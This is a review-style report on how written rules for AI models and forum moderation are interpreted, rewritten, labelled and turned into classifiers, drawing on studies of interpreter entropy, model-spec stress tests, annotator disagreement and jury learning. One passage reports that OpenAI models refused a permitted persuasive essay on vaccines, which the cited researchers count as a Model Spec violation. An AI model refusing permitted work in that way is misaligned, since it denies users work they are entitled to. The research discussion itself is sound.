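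Restricting the permitted strategies can raise entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it should lower entropy or leave it unchanged because there are fewer readings to choose from. If twelve interpreters split 9–3 and a restriction excludes six of the nine, the remaining six split 3–3 and entropy rises from 0.81 to 1. The effect depends on which readings the restriction removes. The researchers acknowledge that models may also fail to follow the strategy.

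A strategy can also create disagreement where the models had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues separated the conversations on which the models had initially disagreed from those on which they had agreed. Every strategy except surplus meaning raised entropy on the agreed conversations by more, on average, than it lowered entropy on the disputed ones. The overall average still fell because 86% of the conversations were initially disputed.

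Lower entropy also doesn't show which strategy to choose. Moderators who all read "low-effort" broadly might keep the ceiling post as consistently as moderators who all read it narrowly would remove it.

### Rewriting the rule

The second experiment left the interpreters alone and changed the rule. He and colleagues stated the aim as an optimisation problem:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\Big[\max_{s} D_C(s) + \lambda\,\Omega(C)\Big].$$

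The best set of rules $C^*$ minimizes disagreement on its worst scenario plus a penalty $\Omega$, weighted by $\lambda$, for faults such as excessive length or distance from the original text. In practice, the researchers simplified this to the average disagreement over a small set of difficult conversations.

This time, the interpreters were a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with each of the twelve strategies. The researchers picked the five rules these twelve interpreters disagreed on most, and for each rule collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning at least four of the twelve dissented. A smaller Qwen model then rewrote the rules by one of two methods.

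In the prompting method, the small model was given three disputed conversations and wrote ten candidate rules. The program kept the candidate with the lowest average entropy and started again from it. This continued for up to ten rounds, stopping early if a round reduced the average entropy by less than 0.01.

The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the small model tries out rewrites and adjusts its weights towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

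$$r = 0.8\,(1 - \bar{D}) + 0.2\,(1 - d),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the average entropy on the difficult conversations and $d$ is the edit distance from the original rule, counted in characters and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

When the small model trains on one rule and that rule's own disputed conversations, the unedited rule scores at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28. A rewrite that changes half the text and cuts entropy to 0.1 scores 0.82, and a completely different sentence that ends all disagreement scores 0.80. The penalty therefore favours the smaller of two equally effective edits, but it is too weak to prevent a rewrite that changes the rule's subject. Adding the word "not" can also reverse a rule with almost no penalty, because the penalty measures changes in spelling rather than meaning.

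The rewrites worked well by the researchers' measure. One rule changed from "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" to "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and its average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The other four rules started between 0.265 and 0.345 and ended between 0.016 and 0.096.

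These conversations were new, but the judge and its twelve strategies were the ones used in training. To a human reader, "prioritize actions that reduce" is no more exact than "minimize", so the gain may depend on how this model reads the two phrases. Qwen's twelve readings also differed on different rules from the ones that had divided the five models. The rule on freedom of thought was among the five chosen for rewriting, although it had caused unusually little disagreement between the models. The rule on equality had divided the five models more than any other, but disagreement among Qwen's readings of it never exceeded 0.029 bits. Twelve prompts to one model are therefore a poor substitute for a panel of different models, and probably a worse one for a panel of people.

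### When agreement comes from changing the norm

A rewrite might reduce disagreement by changing what the rule requires, so He et al. asked seven annotators whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning. They scored the answers 1 for "mostly preserved", 0 for "unsure" and −1 for "significantly changed". After the small model had learned to rewrite all five rules through reinforcement learning, its revisions had average scores between 0.43 and 1, and most annotators thought each revision had kept the rule's meaning.

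The prompting method passed the majority test on only one rule out of five. It rewrote a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters of any school can agree on whether a response contains a song, and nearly every response will break the new rule. Their verdicts will therefore be almost unanimous but unrelated to long-term risk.

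A subtler change got through. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but the version the researchers selected says only that they must not "promote or condone" these things. Suppose a student asks how much cotton slave plantations exported in 1850, and the model replies with a figure and a source. The reply clearly passes the new rule because it doesn't promote or condone slavery. It might not pass the old rule, because it doesn't oppose slavery either. The rewrite removed this doubt by dropping the requirement to express opposition.

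That may well be the better rule, since few people who ask for an export figure want a lecture with it. But adopting it is a decision about the norm, and someone with the authority to make that decision should make it knowingly. The seven annotators' average for this revision was 0.43, the lowest of the five. Since a majority of them saw no substantial change, at least one must have thought the meaning had changed significantly.

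Even if the norm stays the same, a unanimous verdict is stronger evidence when the judges are more independent. Five independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would all be wrong in about 3 cases out of 10,000, while five copies of one such judge would all be wrong in 2,000. Real panels fall between these extremes because models learn from overlapping text and often from similar feedback. The five-model panel contained two same-family pairs. In the rewriting experiment, all twelve interpreters shared one set of Qwen weights, so any bias in Qwen could affect all twelve votes.

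He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. They call their choice of strategies ad hoc and say that ethical, political or cultural traditions could supply other readings. Three or four of the twelve strategies captured most of the disagreement, which could mean either that reasonable readings vary less than expected or that the list has gaps. They tested only WildChat conversations. They also accept that people sometimes want ambiguity, because it can help drafters reach a compromise and leaves room for unforeseen circumstances.

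### How much discretion principles leave

A rule that everyone reads the same way may still give little help in choosing between two responses. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied the latitude that annotators have when they decide which response is better, which they call alignment discretion. They looked at which response each principle favours and distinguished three situations:

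- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, so the annotator has no discretion.
- Conflict: two principles favour different responses. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" fits a principle of referring people to experts. The annotator has to decide which principle prevails.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response, and the annotator is free to choose on any ground or none.

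Buyl and colleagues warn that more specific principles can reduce conflict but increase indifference. The rewritten rule on cruelty may have this effect. If one answer about slave plantations condemns slavery and another gives only the figures, the old rule favours the first. The new rule allows both, so whoever compares them needs another reason to choose.

To measure discretion in practice, the researchers used two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which people had chosen the safer or better of two responses. They had GPT-4o decide which response was favoured by each of 21 principles, taken from a project that asked members of the public what rules an AI model should follow. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, people still chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data and in 14–20% of cases in the PKU data,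 depending on whether people were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality.

Buyl and colleagues overstate their case when they call these choices arbitrary. The annotators had not worked from those 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators rely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. They may have had good reasons that were not on the list, or GPT-4o may have misread a principle. When GPT-4o chose between the responses itself, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o having also determined the consensus. The 28.9% is better understood as a measure of disagreement between the annotators' choices and GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

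Pairs on which principles conflict are more informative because they show which principle an annotator tends to favor. The researchers used these pairs to rank all the principles for each annotator, with a method similar to chess ratings. They then compared rankings by the share of principle pairs in opposite order. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o's ranking differed from the human annotators' on 35% of principle pairs, or about 74 of 210. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train other models, came closer. Two that the researchers trained differed from the human annotators on 14% and 21% of principle pairs.

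This resemblance disappeared in the next step of training. A version of Llama-3 trained with one of these reward models differed from people on 71% of pairs, compared with 69% without that training. The researchers measured this by asking the model to choose between two responses, so its own answers to users might have shown a smaller gap. Still, even when a reward model has learned its annotators' priorities, a developer can't assume that the model trained with it has learned them too.

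Some developers deliberately leave the model to weigh principles against each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised Anthropic's approach for not explicitly specifying how a model should behave when principles conflict.

### Stress tests of published specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec is more detailed, and several teams have tested whether more detail produces consistent verdicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models responded to more than 300,000 requests, and another model scored how strongly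 each response favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

The researchers then had three judge models check the responses of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. A response failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests where the five differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they differed least. Zhang and colleagues take a failure by all five as a sign of a problem in the specification, because if very different answers all fail, there may be no compliant answer. In one case, supplying some risky information broke a safety rule, but refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions" because the user might have been a genuine researcher. However, difficult requests also cause ordinary mistakes, so the higher failure rate alone isn't proof that the specification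 is at fault.

The percentages also depend on the judges. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the share of requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Two judges agreed on about 72% of responses on average, which sounds high. But each judge flagged about 40% of responses, so two judges answering at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a panel achieves:

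$$\kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42.$$

Many of the disputes arose because a phrase had two definite readings. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 passed the response on the grounds that it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. The drafters could settle this by adding a sentence on whether omissions count as inaccuracies.

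But searching for disagreement between models misses cases where they agree and still break the rules. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this violated the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and includes an example where the model should help a tobacco company with a business plan. If the refusals were right, the Model Spec needs an exception.

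Judges can also agree on a verdict that defeats a rule's purpose. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm required models to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them non-compliant even though CPR would prevent the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the rule's wording and the judges' adherence to it.

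Their main measure is vulnerable to the same error. A developer's model judges its own responses against the developer's rules. The average share that passed was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. If a model misreads a rule in the same way when it answers and when it judges, the response passes. The figures are also hard to compare across companies because each company's model was judged against a different document. Google's was a set of 23 rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow.

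OpenAI now publishes its own test of how well its models comply with the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026) report in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The 596 prompts cover 225 clauses and describe everyday situations, not the forced dilemmas that Zhang and colleagues used, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Some of the rise is due to changes OpenAI made to the Model Spec after training the older models.

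The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, receives the whole Model Spec and a short note on what compliance means for the prompt. In one prompt, a bot may reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three. Under the note, anything other than one haiku fails. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the notes made grading more accurate in practice. To check each note, people labelled sample responses as compliant or not, and the researchers compared these labels with the grader's verdicts. When a label and a verdict differed, the researchers looked for a mistake in the note, in the grader's reading of it or in the label. This tests the grader against a decision that somebody at OpenAI has made about the case, which agreement among models can't do. The 87% is therefore a score for following the Model Spec together with 596 short rulings on how to apply it.

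## Whose judgment supplies the labels

When people at OpenAI labelled sample responses to check a grader, they were also deciding what the Model Spec requires in those cases. People who label a classifier's training examples make such decisions on a much larger scale, and the classifier learns their standard. If professional plumbers label the repair forum's old posts, it will learn which posts plumbers consider lacking enough detail to answer, and it may learn a more lenient standard from newcomers' labels. Whoever commissions the labels has to choose who does the labelling, what question the labellers answer, and how to combine conflicting answers.

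### Labels from past moderation

The easiest labels to obtain are the moderators' own past decisions. A removal shows that a moderator (or a bot) objected to a comment, but a comment may have stayed up because no moderator saw it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated how many Reddit comments broke norms that most of the site shares, such as the norm against personal attacks. Moderators had removed 4.86% of the comments that broke these norms in 2016–2017 and 10.54% in 2020.

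Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 comments are violations and moderators remove five of them. A developer who treats every surviving comment as acceptable will mislabel the other 95, and a classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would miss 95% of the violations. Actual removal rates also vary by type of violation. Moderators removed only about 4% of politically inflammatory comments, while the highest removal rates were for links to pornography and for comments that abused or criticized moderators. Test sets built from moderators' records, such as PluRule, contain any errors in those records.

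One remedy is to train the classifier only on comments that a moderator certainly reviewed, such as the reported comments in the survey by Koshy and colleagues. But that training set would contain many disputed cases and few ordinary ones.

### A labeller's own view or a guideline

A forum that pays for new labels can ask people for their own views, or ask them to apply a view set out in a written guideline, whether or not they share it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive labelling produces a detailed survey of opinion. The paper argues that developers should choose one approach deliberately, because a dataset that mixes the two neither records the range of opinion nor applies one policy consistently.

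They showed the difference by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20 and having each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
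| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The first group's 73.9% agreement is only modestly above the roughly 67% expected by chance, a figure calculated from kappa. The people with a short definition did no better, and the posts they disagreed about weren't systematically different from those that divided the first group. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A forum that gives its labellers only the line "No low-effort posts" should expect them to do the same.

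Disagreement between labellers is easier to interpret when they are applying a guideline. Either someone misapplied the guideline or it was unclear, and the moderators can find out which and correct it. In a survey of personal views, disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels alone don't show which. Surveys also need many people. In one toxicity study cited by Röttger and colleagues, 641 people supplied labels for only 15 examples. But surveys can reveal differences that a single guideline would hide. For example, non-Black labellers have been found to be more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

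Members can read a guideline and dispute the view it contains. But *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, and proposes that they should. On the repair forum, the label "remove: no model number" would let a moderator check the reason. If the forum later dropped the model-number requirement, the team would also know which labels to redo.

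### Judging features and judging violations

The repair forum's revised rule suggests a shortcut. Labellers could answer factual questions, such as whether a post describes a symptom, and a program could use their answers to determine whether the post breaks the rule, without asking anyone whether it should be removed.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same labels as asking about the violation directly. They invented four codes, each of which prohibited three features: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs and an online forum's comment policy. The meal policy, for example, ruled out a high sugar content. For each code they collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so that 20 people labelled every item in each of two conditions:

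- In the descriptive condition, participants said whether each of the three features was present. They didn't see the code. If a participant found any of the features, the researchers counted that as a judgment of "violation".
- In the normative condition, participants read the code and said whether the item violated it. They then selected the features that justified their answer.

("Descriptive" has a different meaning here from the one Röttger and colleagues give it. By the definitions in this experiment, even their guideline group was answering a factual question, because the group decided whether a post met the criteria for hate speech and not whether it broke a platform's policy.)

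The two conditions should logically have produced the same verdicts, but people found more violations when they were asked only about features. The share of labellers who found a violation differed by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The verdicts differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of meals. This rose to 63% among the more contentious meals, where at least a fifth of the feature-based verdicts went against the majority.

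Combining features might explain part of the gap. If labellers wrongly see each of three features 5% of the time, they will wrongly find at least one about 14% of the time. But 11 of the 12 individual features also had higher rates in the descriptive condition, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Telling participants what the features were for (whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", for instance) did not close the gap. Verdicts also didn't change significantly when participants were asked about compliance instead of violation, or when they assessed the features first.

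The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a mistaken accusation is more likely to harm somebody than a mistaken description. They did not test this explanation. It seems odd to give a meal or a dog the benefit of the doubt, though people may be giving it to the owner.

The gap also appeared in classifiers when the researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments of violation. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged more acceptable items. On average, the loss in accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, although results on comments varied a good deal between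 training runs.

This test counts direct judgments as correct, which makes sense for a forum that wants a classifier to decide as people would. A forum that wants its rule applied to the letter might prefer the feature labels, since people who judge violations directly may be making the kind of unstated exception that Struchiner and colleagues found for the guide dog. Either way, the team should test the classifier on labels collected for the same question it will be used to decide. If it will be used to remove posts, labellers should know that they are deciding whether a post breaks the rule.

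### How far moderators agree with one another and with members

Moderators seem an obvious source of labels because they know the rules and already make these decisions, but they don't always agree with each other. *Venire* found only two studies that had directly tested how often moderators disagree. In one, moderators of a large discussion subreddit gave conflicting labels to 23% of 222 comments, with a kappa of 0.46. In the other, the pilot by Koshy and colleagues, moderators disagreed on about one comment in seven. Across the two studies, 26% to 28% of moderators' new labels differed from what had happened to the comments. A single decision in a moderation log is therefore an uncertain guide to what another moderator on the team would do.

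Moderators may not notice when they disagree with one another. Five of the eight moderators interviewed for *Venire* thought disagreements were rare in their communities. Some had small teams or simple rules, but a moderator of r/ChangeMyView said that moderators there seldom know about one another's decisions. The wording of the question matters too. In an early study that Koshy and colleagues review, moderators on the technology site Slashdot called 92% of one another's decisions "fair", but a moderator can think a decision is fair and still have made a different one.

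Moderation logs show more about the disagreements that do surface. Alipour and colleagues found that trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, while breaches of format rules made up about 11% of undisputed cases. Moderators have to judge intent to recognise trolling, but not to check a character count. Many other disputes were corrections of crude filters. For example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. The paper's figures for disputes between humans alone conflict (54% of disputed actions in one count and 8% of action sequences in another), so they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often human moderators overrule each other.

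When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average, across 11,587 pairs of conflicting decisions. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose starting dates span more than a decade, and senior moderators may have more authority to overrule others without having better judgment.

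Agreement with members is weaker, as the low correlations on r/ChangeMyView showed. Koshy and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of people whose Reddit posts had recently been removed. 73% had not suspected that this would happen, although almost half said they had read the rules first. 60% thought the removal unfair, but people are biased about their own posts, so this figure probably overstates how many members would object.

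Members are also harder to sample than moderators. The r/ChangeMyView survey went to 8,376 people, and 798 completed it. Respondents whose accounts the researchers could check had made a median of 4 comments on the forum in the previous month, compared with 9 in the wider group that received the survey. The main results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Only two participants judged each comment, which is enough to estimate a correlation across many comments but not to learn what the community thought of any one comment.

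### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement limits how well any classifier can match the people it serves. Suppose a share $p$ of members consider a post a violation. If the classifier flags the post, it agrees with a randomly chosen member with probability $p$, and if it passes the post, with probability $1-p$. The best it can do is the larger of the two:

$$\text{ceiling} = \max(p,\; 1-p).$$

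Choosing at random doesn't help. A classifier that flags the post with probability $q$ agrees with a random member with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which is an average of the same two numbers and can't exceed the larger. Over $N$ posts, the ceiling on average agreement is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(p_i,\; 1-p_i).$$

Say the repair forum has ten posts. On six of them, 95% of members agree on the verdict, and on the other four, 60% do. Fixed verdicts can then agree with members at most (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 81% of the time, even with more data or computing power.

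A classifier that always sides with the majority reaches this ceiling, and if the test labels are majority votes, it scores 100%. That score leaves out the 19% of members' judgments that differ from the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.73 when researchers took account of dissenting labels.

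Two members agree with each other at a rate below the ceiling. On a post that divides members 60–40, two of them give the same verdict with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and over the ten posts they agree about 75% of the time. A classifier can therefore agree with members more often than they agree with one another, so it could meet a higher standard than "as consistent as a human".

The same reasoning turns an observed rate of disagreement into a range for the ceiling. If two random judges disagree on a share $d$ of items, then

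$$1 - d \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is lowest when the judges split evenly on some items and are unanimous on the rest, and highest when every item divides them in the same proportion. For the moderators who disagreed on 23% of comments, it lies between 77% and 87%. This range applies to that sample of comments, not to everything posted on the forum, where easy cases are more common.

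Real classifiers may fall well below the ceiling. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models a subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether a comment should be approved or removed. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, had an average F1 over the two verdicts of 0.61 on cases that humans had decided without a dispute. On cases where human moderators had contradicted each other, it scored about 0.51, close to guessing. The recorded outcome in those cases may have depended on which moderator looked last. But the score was also low on the undisputed cases. The models saw neither the thread nor the commenter's history, so missing context may explain as much of the error as disagreement does.

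### Majority votes, distributions and juries

Most datasets combine conflicting labels by majority vote, which works well when the conflicts come from careless mistakes. If each of five labellers independently misjudges a clear case 10% of the time, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Majority vote works badly when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of members would remove a post. A random panel of five will vote for removal only 68% of the time, so the label treated as correct will contradict the community's majority nearly a third of the time. Majority vote can also hide a minority's objections. If a fifth of members find a certain kind of joke insulting, panels will label nearly every such joke "acceptable", and the classifier will learn to give those members' objection almost no weight.

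A developer can keep the information by training on the distribution of labels. If three of five labellers want the ceiling post removed, its target is 0.6 instead of 1. For a target $p$ and a prediction $q$, the usual training penalty is

$$-\big[\,p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)\,\big],$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. The classifier therefore learns to predict how many labellers would object. With only five labels, the target for a single post is rough (its standard error is about 22 percentage points when opinion divides 60–40), but the classifier can learn from many similar posts at once. The benefit isn't confined to disputed cases. Röttger and colleagues cite work in which models that learned each labeller's answers separately outperformed ordinary ones even at predicting a single combined label.

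Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution shows how many people disagree but not who they are or why. The 40% who would keep the ceiling post could be a random mix of members, or they could include every structural engineer on the forum. A moderator might well decide differently in the second case.

Their alternative, jury learning, lets the operator choose whose predicted opinions count:

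1. Collect labels and record who gave each one, together with characteristics such as age, gender or politics.
2. Train a model to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. It works like a film recommendation system, except that nobody has rated the new item yet, so the model has to rely on the comment's text, the labeller's past ratings and the groups the labeller belongs to.
3. Define a jury. The repair forum might reserve six of twelve seats for tradespeople and six for beginners.
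4. Draw many juries that fit this description, predict every juror's rating, average the ratings within each jury, and take the median of those averages as the verdict.

The researchers tested this on 107,620 social media comments, each rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, missed an individual's rating by 0.90 points on average. Adding only the raters' group memberships reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Most of the gain came from knowing the individual, so seats defined by demographic group are a crude way to represent opinions. The error fell more for Black raters (from 1.12 to 0.65) than for Asian raters (from 0.83 to 0.62). The method also predicted the average rating of ten-person panels more accurately, with an error of 0.27 compared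 with 0.41.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to each choose a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool of raters behind the original dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifier's verdicts. The choice of jury therefore matters, but the study doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, because no real community used them.

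Disagreement among raters also limits jury learning when a platform applies one jury's verdict to everyone. The raters disagreed with one another 35.9% of the time on whether a comment was toxic at all, so a single verdict on each comment could match a random rater on at most 64% to 77% of comments. Predicting each person's judgment separately can beat that limit.

For a small forum, the main obstacle is data. Moderation logs usually contain one decision per post, so they can't be used to train a classifier on the distribution of judgments for each post. They can still be used to train a model of individual labellers if they record who made each decision. *Venire* includes such a model and tests it on the same toxicity ratings by having it pick out comments that split five raters 3–2. Given one such comment and one with at most a single dissenter, the model ranked the split comment higher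 about 74% of the time when it was given the raters' identities, and 69% when it wasn't. The text alone therefore accounts for much of what can be predicted about a dispute, and knowing who the raters are adds a little.

### Noise or part of the norm?

Researchers who treat disagreement as noise can point to the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which detailed guidelines sharply raised agreement among annotators. Consistency also matters to a forum's users. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView told the *Venire* researchers that members of every political camp won't take part unless they feel they are treated fairly.

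But the guideline group agreed on what a document required. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's view of hateful speech changed, so people may have disagreed as much as before without the labels showing it. Gordon and colleagues report that on one toxicity task, even after correcting for slips, an average of over a third of labellers disagreed with a "toxic" label. If a norm is what members of a community expect of one another, a single label misdescribes it when a third of them expect something else.

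Disagreement between labellers can reflect error on some posts and a real difference of opinion on others. Showing labellers some posts twice, a few weeks apart, can help distinguish the two. A labeller who reverses their own verdict was probably unsure or careless. If two labellers give opposite verdicts both times, their disagreement is stable, and averaging their labels would hide it. Neither a single round of labels nor the entropy of a panel of model interpreters can distinguish error from stable disagreement.

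The forum has to keep or remove each post even when its members disagree, but it doesn't have to settle their disagreements in the training data. If the team records who gave each label and combines the labels only when it has to decide on a post, it can later change how it combines them without collecting new ones. Members can also debate that method, which they can't do if the team reduced the labels to a majority vote before training the classifier.

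### Moderators or members as the authority

Moderators have a good claim to decide how a rule applies. They have read it, they answer for the results, and they see patterns of behaviour that a member judging one comment would miss. Koshy and colleagues accept that a gap between moderators and members can be deliberate. In a fast-growing forum, for example, moderators may put long-standing members' wishes ahead of newcomers'.

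Community members have a claim to supply the labels because the standard is supposed to be theirs. Moderators aren't a representative sample of members. One large study that Koshy and colleagues review found that moderators tend to value diversity in a community more than users do, and democracy less. Yet members don't always want to be the judges. In one experiment, users thought decisions by juries of users were more just than an algorithm's, but in another, users considered expert panels more legitimate than juries.

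Members of r/ChangeMyView supported the text of the rules but not many of the individual decisions, which suggests a division of labour in which moderators write the rules and members help to apply them. Jury learning could give seats to both moderators and members, though Gordon and colleagues make whoever builds the classifier responsible for allocating them. Their software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. They offer this as a way to see how much a decision depends on the jury, but an operator who wanted a particular result could use it to choose the jurors.

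Moderators have the weakest claim to label comments about themselves, because abuse and criticism of moderators were among the violations they removed most often. A forum could use its moderators' labels for low-effort posts but ask members to label complaints about moderation.

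## How a classifier is given the norm: past decisions, written policy or precedents

Once the repair forum has labels it trusts, it still has to get the norm into the classifier. The moderators can train the classifier on old decisions, give it the written rules along with each new post, or show it a few decided cases that resemble the new post. If $\theta$ stands for the weights that training fixes, these designs compute

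$$f_\theta(x), \qquad f_\theta(x, R), \qquad f_\theta(x, P),$$

where $x$ is the post, $R$ the written rules and $P$ a handful of precedents. With the first design, moderators who change their minds about the norm need new weights. With the others, they can edit the rules or swap the cases. A developer can also supply rules and precedents together.

### Training on past decisions

In the first design, each training example is a post with a label, such as "remove". Training adjusts the classifier's weights until its scores fit the labels, and the finished classifier returns a score for each possible label. The rules affect the classifier only through the people who applied them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement on large platforms, where policy experts write guidelines, annotators label content by them and engineers train a model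 on the labels. One advantage is that, with thousands of examples, annotators' occasional misreadings of the guidelines tend to average out.

A classifier trained on past decisions keeps applying the old policy after the policy changes. Suppose the forum has trained a classifier on 5,000 old posts, and moderators removed 400 of them only because the author gave no model number. If the team drops that requirement, those 400 labels are wrong, and the classifier will keep removing such posts until someone finds and corrects the labels and retrains it. Few platforms do this thoroughly, because going back over old data is often impractical, as Palla and colleagues note.

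A small forum may not have 5,000 decisions. Mazzoni and Failla recount that Crossmod, a system built for Reddit moderators in 2019, used other communities' decisions as signals for communities with little data of their own. That is sensible for norms most of Reddit shares, but it would lead to wrong decisions on a forum like r/RoastMe. NormVio, a dataset of moderated Reddit comments that Park and colleagues released in 2021, records which subreddit each comment came from, so a developer can fit and test a classifier on one community's standard at a time. Neither approach gives the classifier the rules themselves.

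Training on a fixed set of labels can also be hard to undo. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky using Bluesky's own label definitions. One of the models they tested was Llama Guard 4, which Meta had trained to sort content into its own list of harms. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it was built from, scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. The specialised training seems to have made the model worse at following rules other than Meta's. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so the scores are imprecise, but the specialised model also did worse on the two sets of posts in which violations were common.

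### Putting the written policy in the prompt

Palla and colleagues call the second design "policy-as-prompt". The developer writes a prompt that contains a short instruction, the policy text, the post and sometimes a few examples. A language model computes how likely each possible answer is, and the developer restricts the answers to the permitted labels. Moderators change the norm by editing the policy text.

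*Watch Your Language*, an early baseline, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and had it moderate old comments from each. In the median subreddit, 83% of the comments it flagged had been removed (its precision), but it judged only 64% of all the comments correctly (its accuracy).

The wording of a written policy can affect how accurately a classifier applies it. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests that people had typed into a music service, which moderators had labelled as acceptable or as falling under a category such as hate or self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version. Switching from plain text to a data format such as XML or JSON also changed accuracy.

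Two versions with nearly equal average accuracy gave different labels to some of the same requests, and their accuracy differed from one category to another. One altered only the punctuation and averaged 78.90%, and the other was more concise and averaged 78.97%. If each version is wrong on about 21% of requests and the mistakes don't overlap, the two could disagree on as many as 42%. For members whose posts fall in that group, the decision would depend on minor differences in punctuation or wording. Trained classifiers have a similar problem, since two equally accurate models may label the same post differently because of something as minor as the random seed. But a moderator is much more likely to edit a comma than to retrain a model, and probably won't expect the edit to change any labels.

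More policy text usually helps if it adds new information. In the playlist test, average accuracy rose as the researchers added facts and examples to the policy, although some categories gained more than others. Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into definitions of the labels, the principles behind them and detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes. With only the definitions, models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. The detailed rules cut flagging by roughly half and raised F1 by up to 25%.

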